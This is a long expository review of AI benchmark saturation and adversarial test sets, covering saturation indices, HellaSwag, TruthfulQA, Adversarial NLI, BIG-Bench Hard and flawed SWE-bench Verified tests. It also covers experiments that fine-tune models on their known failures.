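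The index is useful for screening because it needs only public scores. Anyone can rank dozens of benchmarks by how tightly the leaders cluster, or follow one benchmark over time with the settings fixed, and then examine the worst cases properly. But the index is a poor basis for deciding whether to retire one subset. If the best and fifth-best assistants on the market scored 99% and 96% on the shop's 200 return questions, as versions 4 and 3 did, S would be 0.77 and the subset would count as highly saturated, but the paired test found the difference between those two versions barely significant.

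The index also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench has the highest value of the five, 0.99, although its best models score only about 79%. The paper's case study calls this stagnation, but the benchmark still carries the label "very high saturation".

### Which benchmarks scored high on the index

With the square-root setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were very high. Counting all items would lower S wherever the first and fifth models differ, so the count could not exceed 29.

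By this measure, 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous 24 months were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old, but the trend was not statistically significant. The figure for newer benchmarks is more useful for planning a test set because it shows that many were saturated within two years of release.

Larger test sets had lower saturation, and age and size were the most consistent predictors in Akhtar and colleagues' regression on all the properties together. Part of the size effect is built into the formula. If MATH-500 had 50,000 problems and the same top scores, S would fall from 0.92 to 0.42. The advice to use larger test sets still holds because they can detect smaller differences, and it matters especially for adversarial subsets, which are often small.

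The researchers found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, even though models cannot train on unpublished test items, and they advise against relying on secrecy alone. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If about half of all benchmarks are saturated, four private ones would all escape saturation by chance about one time in 16. Even a perfect record would therefore have been weak evidence that privacy helps, and the study could have missed a large benefit.

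The findings about other design choices are also tentative. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Questions with free-form answers did no better than multiple choice. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age. Several of the expert-written benchmarks had not saturated at the time, including BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks on which earlier models had done badly. The researchers also recommend refreshing the items regularly, but LiveBench, which does this, had the highest index of their five case studies.

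### Plateaus that ended

An earlier survey, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), tracked the best score on each benchmark over time. It used results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, a website that collected published scores. Only 51% of the benchmarks had results from three or more points in time, so about half had hardly any history to study.

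The researchers then used an algorithm to group the 1,079 score curves that had at least five successive records over at least a year by shape. In 460 curves the best score kept rising. In 378, or 35%, it rose quickly and then flattened. The remaining 241 curves stayed flat for a time and then jumped.

Retiring the benchmarks in that last group during their flat stretch would have discarded tests that later showed progress again. Some of the 378 flat curves may have jumped after the data end in mid-2022, so the shares are not the odds that a given plateau will end.

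Ott and colleagues give three possible reasons for a plateau: the technology may have stopped improving, researchers may have lost interest in the benchmark, or the scores may have reached its ceiling. Their method cannot tell these apart. They had no way of finding the true ceiling of thousands of benchmarks, so they measured each improvement as a share of the total rise on record:

r = (new best score − previous best score) / (last best score − first score)

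Suppose the best score on one benchmark goes from 40% to 50% to 55%, and on another from 70% to 90% to 100%. As shares of the total gain, the improvements are 0.67 and 0.33 on both, although the first benchmark is far from solved and the second is completely solved. The survey therefore measured how the best published scores moved. It did not test whether the leading models differed significantly, or whether their scores were near the limit the items allowed.

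### Replaying saturation with the hard items hidden

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* uses a judge model to compare correct solutions to saturated items. The study requires a benchmark whose scores no longer separate the models and a reliable measure of the models' actual ability.

The researchers solved this by replaying past releases. To predict the ability of models released in late 2025, for example, they took the three strongest models from early 2025 and hid every item that at least one of them had failed. The remaining items, which all three had solved, served as the saturated benchmark. The value to predict was each newer model's ability on the hidden items, measured with item response theory. The prediction methods received only transcripts in which a model had solved a saturated item. Each transcript was the full record of the model's work, including its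 reasoning and tool use. The main test covered 16 open-weight models from late 2025 and early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

The method that worked best was pairwise judging, the comparison of two correct solutions to the same item. The judge was itself one of the strongest older models, and it saw each pair in both orders, because judges can favour whichever solution comes first. If the judge prefers one model in w out of n comparisons with another, the method turns this into

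ℓ = ln( (w + 1) / (n − w + 1) )

The researchers fitted a slope k that links ℓ to the difference in ability, using pairs of older models whose abilities are known. They then estimated each new model's ability as an older model's ability plus ℓ/k. For example, if the judge prefers a new model in 30 of 40 comparisons with an older model of ability 1.0, then ℓ = ln(31/11) ≈ 1.04, and with k = 0.8 the estimate is 1.0 + 1.3 = 2.3. The final prediction averages these estimates over all the older models and benchmarks, with more weight on benchmarks where the judge's preferences tracked ability closely.

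The researchers compared this with simpler methods. One asked a judge to rate each transcript on its own from 1 to 10. Another used countable features such as length, hedging words and number of tool calls. A third used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content. The baseline assigned every new model the average ability of the older ones.

| Method | Mean squared error | p-value, main test | p-value, squared errors only |
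|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.37 | | |
| Countable features | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.064 |
| Embeddings | 1.01 | 0.46 | below 0.001 |
| Rating each transcript alone | 1.01 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.26 | 0.005 | below 0.001 |

Pairwise judging reduced error 5.3-fold and was the only method that beat the baseline significantly on the paper's main test. That test also penalises a method for being confident and wrong, with confidence based on how well the method predicts the older models. Embeddings and single ratings also beat the baseline significantly on squared errors alone, but their gains were small.

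The 5.3-fold figure averages very different subjects. In coding the error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, and in cybersecurity from 1.39 to 0.26. In science and mathematics the improvement was not significant on the main test. A separate statistical model that allowed for differences between subjects estimated the error at 42% of the baseline's (range 20% to 93%), a reduction of about 2.4-fold. A prediction that extended the previous half-year's progress would also be harder to beat than the baseline.

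The judge can also prefer the better model for a bad reason. In one physics example, two models both gave the right answer, and the judge preferred the one that included a full derivation, missing an error in it. That model did have much higher ability on the hidden items, so the verdict was right, but it was based on the presence of a derivation, not its quality. A developer who trained a model to write longer derivations could presumably win such comparisons without making the model more capable. More judging does not remove this kind of error. In mathematics for early 2026, predictions became worse as the judge read more items.

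The clearest failure was the judges' underestimate of the first reasoning models, in early 2025. In mathematics, the mean squared error of pairwise judging was 6.20 for the five reasoning models, compared with 0.24 for the three other models of that period. The judges placed the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units below their measured ability. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error only to 3.37, a change that was not statistically significant. Models that solve easy items in similar ways can differ greatly on hard ones, and calibrating a judge on one generation does not show how the next will differ. This seriously limits the use of judges to detect a sudden advance that a saturated test hides.

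A developer could still use the method with some care. It needs older models whose abilities the developer can measure, and the shop could use the saved correct answers of versions 1 to 3 as the reference for versions 4 and 5. Version 3's answers would be especially valuable, because dropping the strongest reference models harmed the predictions much more than dropping the weakest. Outsiders often cannot see a commercial model's reasoning, but in a small test on coding, pairwise judging without the reasoning still beat the baseline for all six commercial models. The method would not show that the weakness is gone, however, because it predicts general ability in a subject, and an assistant can become more capable overall while still overlooking exceptions in a returns policy.

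### What these records leave out

A leaderboard can show that scores have converged, but not why. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that older benchmarks saturate because developers have optimised against them for longer, but they acknowledge that their analysis does not identify the cause. In their data, the 40 benchmarks with documented problems, such as wrong labels or contamination, were more saturated than the other 20, but they were also about 21 months older on average. The problems may have raised the scores, or people may have had more time to find problems in the older benchmarks.

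Records also omit unpublished scores. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, collected published results in August 2026 and found no MMLU or MATH-500 scores for the leading models they surveyed, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The best Indian model in the survey, Sarvam-105B, scored 98.6% on MATH-500, which would have put it third on the leaderboard that Akhtar and colleagues used. But it scored 78.7% on GPQA Diamond, about 15 points behind the leader, and 11.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, against the leader's 64.7%. The MATH-500 leaderboard alone would have made it look close to the best models.

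Once the strongest models leave a leaderboard, its top five are older or weaker models, and an index calculated from them no longer describes the state of the art. A missing score also does not prove that a benchmark is saturated. Agarwal and Jain point out that developers may leave a result out because of cost or for strategic reasons. In their survey, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, but no published score on DeepSWE, a similar test where the best result was only 73%.

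Leaderboards rarely report results for each subset separately, and this is their most important gap for studying adversarial subsets. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 200 of them adversarial. Model A passes 780 of the 800 ordinary items and 120 of the adversarial ones. Model B passes 720 and 180. Both score 90%, so the benchmark appears unable to separate them, although B scores 30 percentage points higher on the adversarial items. Total scores also sometimes separate models that all pass every adversarial item. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark owners report results by subset for this reason. An evaluator deciding whether to retire a subset needs its item-by-item results for current models as well as old ones.

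## How public adversarial test sets have aged

Leaderboards seldom report scores on adversarial subsets separately, but some public benchmarks consist largely or entirely of adversarial items, so their total score is the subset's score. The oldest benchmark discussed here dates from 2018, long enough ago that we can see what raised the scores, what came next, and which faults became apparent only after models improved.

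### SWAG and HellaSwag

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a scene. In one, a woman sits down at a piano on stage, and the right answer is that she puts her fingers on the keys. The right endings came from video captions. For the wrong ones, a language model generated 1,023 candidates per scene, and the researchers chose among them by adversarial filtering. In each round, they trained simple classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones by style, such as length and word choice, then replaced the wrong endings that the classifiers identified with ones that the classifiers misclassified. The classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance. Crowd workers then checked the questions. People answered 88% of them correctly, while the best model of the time answered fewer than 60%.

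Google's language model BERT soon reached 86.7% on SWAG. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why by removing or shuffling parts of the questions. Without the scene, BERT still chose the right ending 74.8% of the time. Shuffling the words inside each ending lowered its score by less than ten points. With both changes, it scored 60.4%, still better than the best earlier model had done on intact questions. BERT had mostly learned to recognise how the machine-written endings were worded.

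A stronger filter alone would not have fixed SWAG. When the researchers repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier, its accuracy on the old endings never fell below about 75%, because nearly all of them contained traces of the model that wrote them. On endings written by OpenAI's GPT, a stronger language model, BERT's accuracy dropped below 30%. So to build HellaSwag, they used GPT to write the endings and BERT-Large to filter them, and added passages from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles. Crowd workers replaced wrong endings that sounded realistic. On the finished set of 70,000 questions, people scored 95.6% and BERT-Large scored 47.3%.

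The fall from 86% to 47% overstates BERT's weakness, because the researchers chose new wrong endings that fooled BERT. The experiments with missing scenes and shuffled words are better evidence, since they used the old questions, which were not chosen that way.

Zellers and colleagues also estimated how much computing it would take to solve HellaSwag. They plotted accuracy against pretraining time and extended the line to human level, which gave a billion hours on one fast graphics processor, or more than 100,000 years, unless methods improved. Methods and hardware both improved, and in March 2023 OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4. The trend, fitted to a few models of one generation, poorly predicted how long the test would last. Once models solved HellaSwag, the researchers planned to build another set in the same format with the best available writer and filter. They would count the underlying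 task as solved only when this no longer produced a hard test.

### What HellaSwag still measures

Developers mostly kept reporting HellaSwag. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis et al., 2025) finds it in the reports for Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3, among others. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash review all 10,042 questions in the public validation set, and compared a sample of its verdicts with those of two human annotators. Gemini agreed with the annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

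| Fault | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| At least one wrong ending is utterly implausible | 85.1% |
| Language errors in the wrong endings | 68.6% |
| Language errors in the right ending | 24.1% |
| More than one ending is correct | 8.0% |
| The marked answer is not the best one | 1.1% |

The implausible endings described in the top row were originally a strength. In 2019 the researchers wanted endings that people would recognize as ridiculous but models would not. Once models could also identify these endings as nonsense, the questions became easy. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, scored 62% overall and 64% on the questions with implausible endings, which implies about 50% on the rest.

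Chizhov and colleagues then removed the scene from each question, or replaced it with meaningless Latin filler, and found that about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters scored about 84% on full questions and 62% with no scene at all. Models could thus answer many HellaSwag questions without reading the scene, which is the problem the benchmark was built to fix. The 22-point gap shows that some questions still require reading it.

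They also present this result as the share of questions that at least one of ten models answered correctly without the scene. That share was 75%, but ten models guessing at random would reach 94%. The agreement figures are more informative. At least five of the ten models were right on 50% of the questions, where guessing would give about 8%, and all ten were right on 18%, where guessing would give almost none.

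HellaSwag can no longer rank the strongest models, but researchers in 2026 still use it on weaker ones. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) counts the HellaSwag questions a model starts and stops answering correctly between two points in its training, which are the same counts a paired test uses. Song and Park found that the confidence of three models with seven to nine billion parameters varied more on HellaSwag than on two other multiple-choice tests, which is consistent with its questions still varying in difficulty for models of that size.

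HellaSwag also has a lower limit. *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026) reports scores between 25.2% and 26.2% for very small models, on 2,000 questions with a random error of about one point. Equal scores in this range may mean only that the test cannot distinguish the models. The paper attributes the low scores mainly to how little text the models were trained on, because a model of similar size with far more training scores about 42%. An evaluator who retires HellaSwag for the best models can still use it for models that score between these extremes.

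Scores on the Chinese set in *HellaSwag-Pro* (2025), an offshoot of HellaSwag, levelled off at a much lower score. To avoid questions with two right answers, *HellaSwag-Pro* dropped wrong options that scored too high, then had people pick the most confusing of the rest. Qwen 2.5 models rose from 59% at 0.5 billion parameters to 67% at 7 billion, but the 14 and 32 billion versions both scored 68%. This looks more like stagnation than saturation, though these models are all from one family, and scores might spread out again with a new kind of model.

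### TruthfulQA and its guessable answers

The answer options in TruthfulQA, another well-known adversarial set, gave away the answers. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released it in 2021 to test whether models repeat popular falsehoods, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. They tried their questions on OpenAI's GPT-3 and discarded most of those it got right, which left 437 "filtered" questions. They then used what they had learned about the model's mistakes to write 380 "unfiltered" questions, which they did not test on it. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones, perhaps because they had learned the falsehoods better.

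The unfiltered questions serve as a control. GPT-3's low score on the filtered questions is partly a result of selection, while its score on the unfiltered ones shows how often the writers could make it fail without knowing its answers. Evaluators can also compare later models' scores on the two sets. If a model has improved only on the filtered questions, it has probably learned those specific items, or the original failures were partly luck. Evaluators can't make this comparison from a single score for all 817 questions.

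Training on human feedback raised scores on TruthfulQA. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model was only slightly better than its predecessor before that training and much better after it. In January 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that part of a high score on the multiple-choice version could also come from the answer options, because the false answers to a question tend to resemble one another. Simple rules applied to the options without the question scored 79.6%. Evans and colleagues responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer to each question.

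The flaw in the multiple-choice version does not affect the original task, in which models write their own answers, so two TruthfulQA scores may come from quite different tests. Akhtar and colleagues calculated a moderate saturation index for TruthfulQA, which makes the test seem useful, but the index cannot show whether the top-scoring model knows more facts or is better at spotting the odd option out.

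### Writing against the current model

Adversarial NLI, which Yixin Nie and colleagues published in 2020, replaced the one-off filter with rounds of writing. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or neither. People saw a passage and a target label, and wrote a statement they hoped the model would label wrongly. When they succeeded, other people checked the label. According to Phang and colleagues, the reference model was BERT-Large in round one and RoBERTa-Large, a stronger model, in rounds two and three. Nie and colleagues retrained the model before each new round on the items collected so far.

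At release, a RoBERTa model trained on all three rounds scored 73.8% on round one, 48.9% on round two and 44.4% on round three, compared with about 33% for guessing. The falling scores show that people could still fool a model that had learned from earlier rounds. They do not measure how much weaker the model was in general, because the writers kept looking for examples it still got wrong.

Phang and colleagues tested a range of models trained only on older, ordinary data. On round one, about half of them scored no better than chance. On rounds two and three, most scored at chance, except for the largest DeBERTa models, and RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance. Random guessing would get a third of the labels right, so a score below that is a result of how the examples were selected. Writers had kept the statements that one version of RoBERTa-Large got wrong, and another version with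 different training still made many of the same errors.

They then measured this penalty more fully. They ranked all 18 models on the full test set, filtered the set with one pretrained model at a time, and recorded the new rank of the model built from the same base. Nearly every model fell several places, except the weakest, which were already at the bottom, and none rose. A company that filters a public test against its own model would therefore tend to push that model, and others built on it, below rivals of equal ability.

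HellaSwag seems to contradict this, because BERT-Large was used to filter it and still got the best score. But the other models in that comparison were weaker, and the best of them reached only 41.7%. Crowd workers had also replaced some of the endings that had fooled BERT, which raised its accuracy. A reference model with a large enough lead can stay ahead after filtering, but the gap on the filtered set does not measure its true lead.

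Phang and colleagues offer two explanations for the changes in rank among unrelated models. Filtered sets may be unreliable for ranking, or such changes may be expected when a strong filter leaves only items on which every model is close to guessing. The second explanation fits the results on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, two test sets of everyday reasoning. Models stayed well above chance on both after filtering, and the stronger ones still tended to rank higher, though not in a fixed order.

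They suggest filtering with a mixed group of models, so that the penalty doesn't fall entirely on one. This costs more and would not remove the bias towards items with disputed labels. They also advise against using the reference model's score to judge how hard a set is. They have less evidence for sets that people write against a model, because only two of the reference models involved were among the 18.

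### The dispute over adversarial collection

Bowman and Dahl had already argued in 2021 that finding items on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. They worried that a new model can score higher just by making different mistakes from the reference model, so a developer could climb the leaderboard by training on data unlike the reference model's, without building a better model. They also objected that adversarial collection removes whatever the reference model already does well. A reading comprehension test might then contain many odd puzzles and almost no ordinary sentences, and a model could get worse at ordinary sentences without any effect on its score.

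Douwe Kiela and colleagues argued the opposite when they presented Dynabench in the same year. Models had taken about 18 years to match people on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only about a year on GLUE, a collection of language tests, and they still failed in simple ways outside the tests. They thought a fixed benchmark is out of date soon after release, and that people who probe the current model will find the failures the benchmark misses. They measured progress by how often people fooled a model, with other people confirming the errors.

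They conceded much of what Bowman and Dahl feared, including that writers who try to fool a model may produce unnatural text and that nobody can include future models in the loop. For the second problem, they proposed using several different models at once, which together should come closer to what is difficult in general. They replied to the complaint that scores from different rounds are not comparable by noting that yearly translation contests had long had the same problem.

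Bowman and Dahl want a score that ranks models fairly, and for that purpose the results of Phang and colleagues mostly support their position. Kiela and colleagues want to keep finding errors, and the below-chance scores on Adversarial NLI show that their method does so. A developer with a subset of its own model's failures usually also wants to keep finding errors.

It is less clear whether adding rounds of new items also delays saturation. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that collecting items adversarially or renewing them regularly may help, and give Dynabench as an example. But the 60 benchmarks they measured include HellaSwag and Adversarial NLI, not Dynabench.

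### Is BIG-Bench Hard solved?

Selection can also apply to whole tasks. In 2022 Mirac Suzgun and colleagues went through BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors, and kept 23 on which no model had beaten the average human rater. The resulting set, BIG-Bench Hard, has 6,511 questions on subjects such as logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects.

Scores on BIG-Bench Hard first rose sharply without a new model. The paper that introduced the set also tested existing models with prompts that had them write out their reasoning before answering. With these prompts, OpenAI's Codex beat the average human rater on 17 of the 23 tasks, and Google's PaLM did so on 10. Much of the models' earlier poor performance came from how evaluators had prompted them.

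By February 2025, Mehran Kazemi and colleagues at Google DeepMind considered BIG-Bench Hard nearly solved, with the best models close to perfect on many tasks. They released BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which replaces each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that needs similar skills. They made the tasks harder in steps until two reference models both scored below 70%. At release, the best general-purpose model scored about 10%, and the best model trained to reason at length scored about 44%.

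These numbers are harmonic means, which fall sharply if a model does badly on even one task. A model that scores 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% and a harmonic mean of 18%. The harmonic mean is a reasonable way to reward all-round ability, but it makes the new set look less saturated than an ordinary average would.

Akhtar and colleagues (2026) list BIG-Bench Hard among the expert-made benchmarks that remain unsaturated despite long exposure. They disagree with Kazemi and colleagues because the two groups use different criteria. Kazemi and colleagues considered how close the best scores were to 100%, while the saturation index measures the gap between the first and fifth models, however high they score. Akhtar and colleagues do not report the five scores they used, but the invented scores in the table below show how both judgements can hold. In this example,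 the best model scores 93% on the 6,511 questions.

| Fifth-best score | Saturation index | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 0.80 | High |
| 90% | 0.63 | Moderate |
| 86% | 0.12 | Low |

The top score is the same in every row, so anyone going by it alone would call the benchmark nearly solved each time. Only in the top row does the index reach 0.7, the level from which Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated. A one-point difference in the fifth score changes whether the benchmark counts as saturated, and leaving one recent model off a leaderboard can easily cause such a difference.

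Neither criterion is enough to decide whether to retire the set. A model at 93% still fails about 456 questions, which leaves plenty of room for a paired test to detect improvements, provided that most of those questions are sound. But if many of the 23 tasks are at the ceiling, the remaining differences come from a few tasks, and those may be the only ones worth keeping. Item-by-item results for current models would show whether this is the case, and would also settle whether the best models can still be told apart.

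### Why the last unsolved items are often faulty

Humanity's Last Exam filtered its questions with several models, much as critics of single-model filtering recommend. Those models scored below 10% on the finished set in January 2025. So did DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released that month, so the questions were hard for more than the models used to filter them. Agarwal and Jain's survey reports a later score of 64.7%, but that model used tools and the models tested at release did not, so part of the rise comes from the tools.

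As scores climb, faulty questions that passed the filter make up a larger share of those models still miss. FutureHouse, a research organisation building AI for science, reviewed the chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. The makers later checked a similar group of subjects themselves and estimated that about 18% of the answers were disputed. FutureHouse partly blamed the review process, which did not require reviewers to verify an answer in full if that would take them more than five minutes. Because the filter kept questions that models got "wrong", it had sent reviewers an unusual number of wrong answer keys, and the review was not strict enough to catch them.

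An adversarial subset can be selected after a benchmark is published. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, is a set of 500 real software problems. Each asks a model to repair a code base, and a program then runs tests on the repair. OpenAI had software developers screen the problems for clarity and fair tests, but it did not select problems because a model had failed them. In February 2026, OpenAI created an adversarial subset when it audited 138 of the problems (27.6%) that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 attempts.

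Of the 138 problems, at least 82 (59.4%) had flawed tests that could reject a correct solution. In 49 cases, the tests required details that the problem description did not mention, such as a particular function name. In 26 cases, they checked for features nobody had asked for. The other seven had various faults.

If models never passed any of the 82 problems with confirmed flaws, the highest possible score on the whole benchmark would be 83.6%, even though the great majority of its problems might be sound. Flawed problems would also make up a growing share of failures as models improved. For a model that fails all 138 audited problems, 59% of the failures are on flawed ones. That share rises to about 75% once the model solves half of the 56 problems without a confirmed flaw, and to 100% once it solves all of them. At that point the set no longer measures improvement, and the remaining unsolved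 problems look like the hardest but are the least useful.

A model can still pass some of the flawed tests, which is a further problem. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems and their solutions in training. A model that remembers the original repair may reproduce the function name that a narrow test requires and pass, while a model that works out its own correct repair fails. Akhtar and colleagues take the same case as evidence that scores can plateau because of the test rather than the models' abilities.

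The rate is probably lower than 59.4% among the other 362 problems. OpenAI chose the 138 because a model had trouble with them, and flawed tests are one cause of such trouble. Phang and colleagues found that annotators agreed less on the remaining items as the filter got stronger, but the researchers could not tell whether those items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. OpenAI's reviewers could tell because they read each problem along with its tests.

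OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. Before deciding that the remaining items in a nearly solved subset are hard, a developer can do a much smaller audit of the same kind by reading the items that several strong models fail on repeated runs.

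## Experiments that train models on their known failures

A developer who has read a model's failures and set aside the faulty items usually wants to fix the rest. The simplest way is to add those failures, or close copies of them, to the model's next round of training. Researchers have run experiments to see what else this changes. The scores that matter are those on new items of the type used in training, on related types left out of training, and on ordinary data.

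The language experiments in this section date from 2019 to 2021. The researchers used models that are small by current standards and trained each one for a single task, such as judging whether a statement follows from a passage. None of the experiments involved training a present-day assistant on harmful requests it had failed to refuse. They show how a targeted fix can go wrong and how to detect such failures, but their percentages don't predict what a developer would see today.

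### When a hundred examples are enough

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, studied challenge sets, which researchers write to expose a suspected weakness. They took models that did well on an ordinary test but badly on a challenge set and trained them further on at most 1,000 challenge examples, stopping once the score on ordinary development data had gone five passes without improving. They then tested the models again on unseen ordinary and challenge examples.

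If the model now does well on both tests, Liu and colleagues conclude that it could handle such items all along and that its original training data lacked them. The challenge set can therefore saturate almost as soon as a developer trains on it.

If neither score moves, they attribute the weakness to the model, which cannot adapt even after seeing examples. Such a set will probably stay informative for longer, because a simple fix doesn't raise scores on it.

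If the ordinary score falls, the challenge examples conflict with the ordinary data. For example, the two sets may have a different mix of correct answers, or one may contain a giveaway that the other lacks.

All three outcomes occurred across the six challenge sets. The first five test inference between sentences, and the last tests reading.

| Challenge set | What its items contain | Gap to the ordinary score | Ordinary score |
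|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the statement | Closes | Holds |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the statement | Closes | Holds |
| Spelling errors | A misspelled word | Remains | Holds |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the passage | Remains | Holds |
| Numerical reasoning | Quantities to compare | Closes | Falls |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence at the end of the passage | About 60% closes | Falls |

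On word overlap and negation, one model closed more than 90% of the gap after training on only 100 examples, equivalent to less than 0.03% of its original training set. But the unseen test items contained the same added phrase as those 100 examples. A model that had learned to disregard "and true is true" would close the gap without getting any better at other sentences that share many words. Ruling that out would require new variants with a different irrelevant phrase.

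Poor scores on the numerical set had led its creators to conclude that models couldn't reason about numbers, but training on 100 examples closed the whole gap for one of the two models. Liu and colleagues doubted that so few examples could teach arithmetic, so they looked for patterns in the set that gave away the answers. They found that 2,664 of its 7,596 items had "more than" or "less than" in the statement, and that 95% of those had the answer "neutral". Three rules of this kind, none involving arithmetic, gave the right answer for 82% of the items, compared with 33% for guessing.

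Gaps that remained are easier to interpret because the researchers reported whichever training setting gave the best challenge score, which favours closing the gap. On the spelling test, the gap didn't close even when they let one model read words letter by letter. The length test is less informative because that model had scored only 2.5% lower on it to begin with.

The method breaks down when nearly all the challenge items have the same answer. In one set that the researchers left out, every answer was "contradiction", so a model could get a perfect score by always giving that answer. The shop's 200 return questions have the same flaw, because refusal is the correct answer to 180 of them.

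Stronger models can also do worse on the original test data after inoculation. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) trained RoBERTa-Large on 100 to 300 altered examples from a task where the model judges statements about a table. The model then did better on the hard altered items and worse on the three original test sets.

### Unlearning a shortcut

Inoculation tests a model only on the weakness shown in the training examples and on the ordinary task. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) also tested for related weaknesses. They suspected that models use a shortcut, judging that a statement follows from a sentence whenever the sentence contains all the statement's words. The shortcut fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not imply that the doctor paid the actor. MNLI, the usual training set, does little to discourage the shortcut,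 since 2,158 of its examples support it and only 261 contradict it.

The HANS test set has 30 sentence patterns with 1,000 items each. The shortcut, or a narrower version of it, gives the right answer for half of the patterns and the wrong answer for the other half. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS it averaged about 98% on the patterns where the shortcut works and 12% on those where it fails, below the 50% that guessing would give.

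McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new sentences with the same 30 patterns to MNLI's 392,702 training examples. BERT scored 100% on every group of patterns in HANS, and its MNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. Judged by those two scores alone, the fix was a complete success. It did much less for a simpler model that ignores word order and so cannot tell who paid whom. That model scored only 26% on the word-overlap patterns where the shortcut fails, and its MNLI score dropped from 72.4% to 66.0%.

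BERT might have memorised the 30 patterns, so the researchers repeated the experiment five times. Each time, they left a different six patterns out of the added examples and tested the model on those six. The table averages the scores they list for each pattern.

| HANS patterns | BERT without the fix | BERT with the fix, on patterns left out of it | BERT with all 30 patterns in the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
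| The shortcut gives the wrong answer | 12% | 56% | 100% |
| The shortcut gives the right answer | 98% | 73% | 100% |
| All patterns | 55% | 64% | 100% |

The fix helped on patterns that BERT had not trained on, but much of the gain disappeared because BERT began to miss questions it used to get right. The score rose only nine points across all the patterns, compared with 45 on the patterns in the fix.

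Results for single patterns show how this happened. In one run, the added examples included passive sentences that do not support the statement paired with them, but none that do. BERT apparently learned that a passive sentence never supports the statement, and its score on passive sentences that do support it fell from 100% to zero. In another run, BERT went from a score of zero to mastering pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "The senator mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senator", without training on any.

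The researchers also tried an outside test about comparisons, such as one animal being nastier than another. HANS contains no comparisons and uses a different vocabulary. On short sentences where the shortcut fails, BERT's score rose from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that most HANS sentences are too short to help with long ones.

Smaller fixes gave more uneven results. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) trained BERT on at most 1,215 added examples made by rearranging sentences. After training on examples with subject and object swapped, BERT scored 100% on the matching HANS pattern, even though the vocabulary differed. On the passive pattern, it scored only 13% after the same training and 1% after training on passive examples. Its MNLI score stayed at 84% throughout, so the ordinary test again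 did not show which weaknesses remained.

### One round of questions that fool a model

The added examples in these studies came from a few templates or rules, which might explain the narrow results. People trying to fool a model can write anything they like. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested whether their questions make better training data, in an experiment that randomised who wrote which kind of question.

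Researchers recruited 741 people to write questions about Wikipedia passages and assigned them at random to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a similar model, ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without seeing any model. All three groups received the same passages and base pay. Writers who faced a model also earned a bonus for each question it got wrong.

For every passage with questions that had fooled BERT, the researchers made three training sets of equal size. One held the questions that fooled BERT, another held a random sample of the questions the same group had written, and the third held questions from the group that wrote without a model. They trained several models on each set, both alone and combined with 23,100 existing questions.

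The next table shows the results for RoBERTa when it also trained on the existing questions. Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the key. The columns for the three earlier adversarial sets and the 12 outside sets show simple averages of the published scores.

| RoBERTa's training data | New questions that fooled BERT | Three earlier adversarial sets | Twelve outside sets | Questions like the existing ones |
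|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing questions only | 7.3 | 26.7 | 46.6 | 73.5 |
| Plus questions that fooled BERT | 49.5 | 36.9 | 42.2 | 72.6 |
| Plus a random sample from the same writers | 47.6 | 37.0 | 47.0 | 72.8 |
| Plus questions written without a model | 41.5 | 28.7 | 47.7 | 73.0 |

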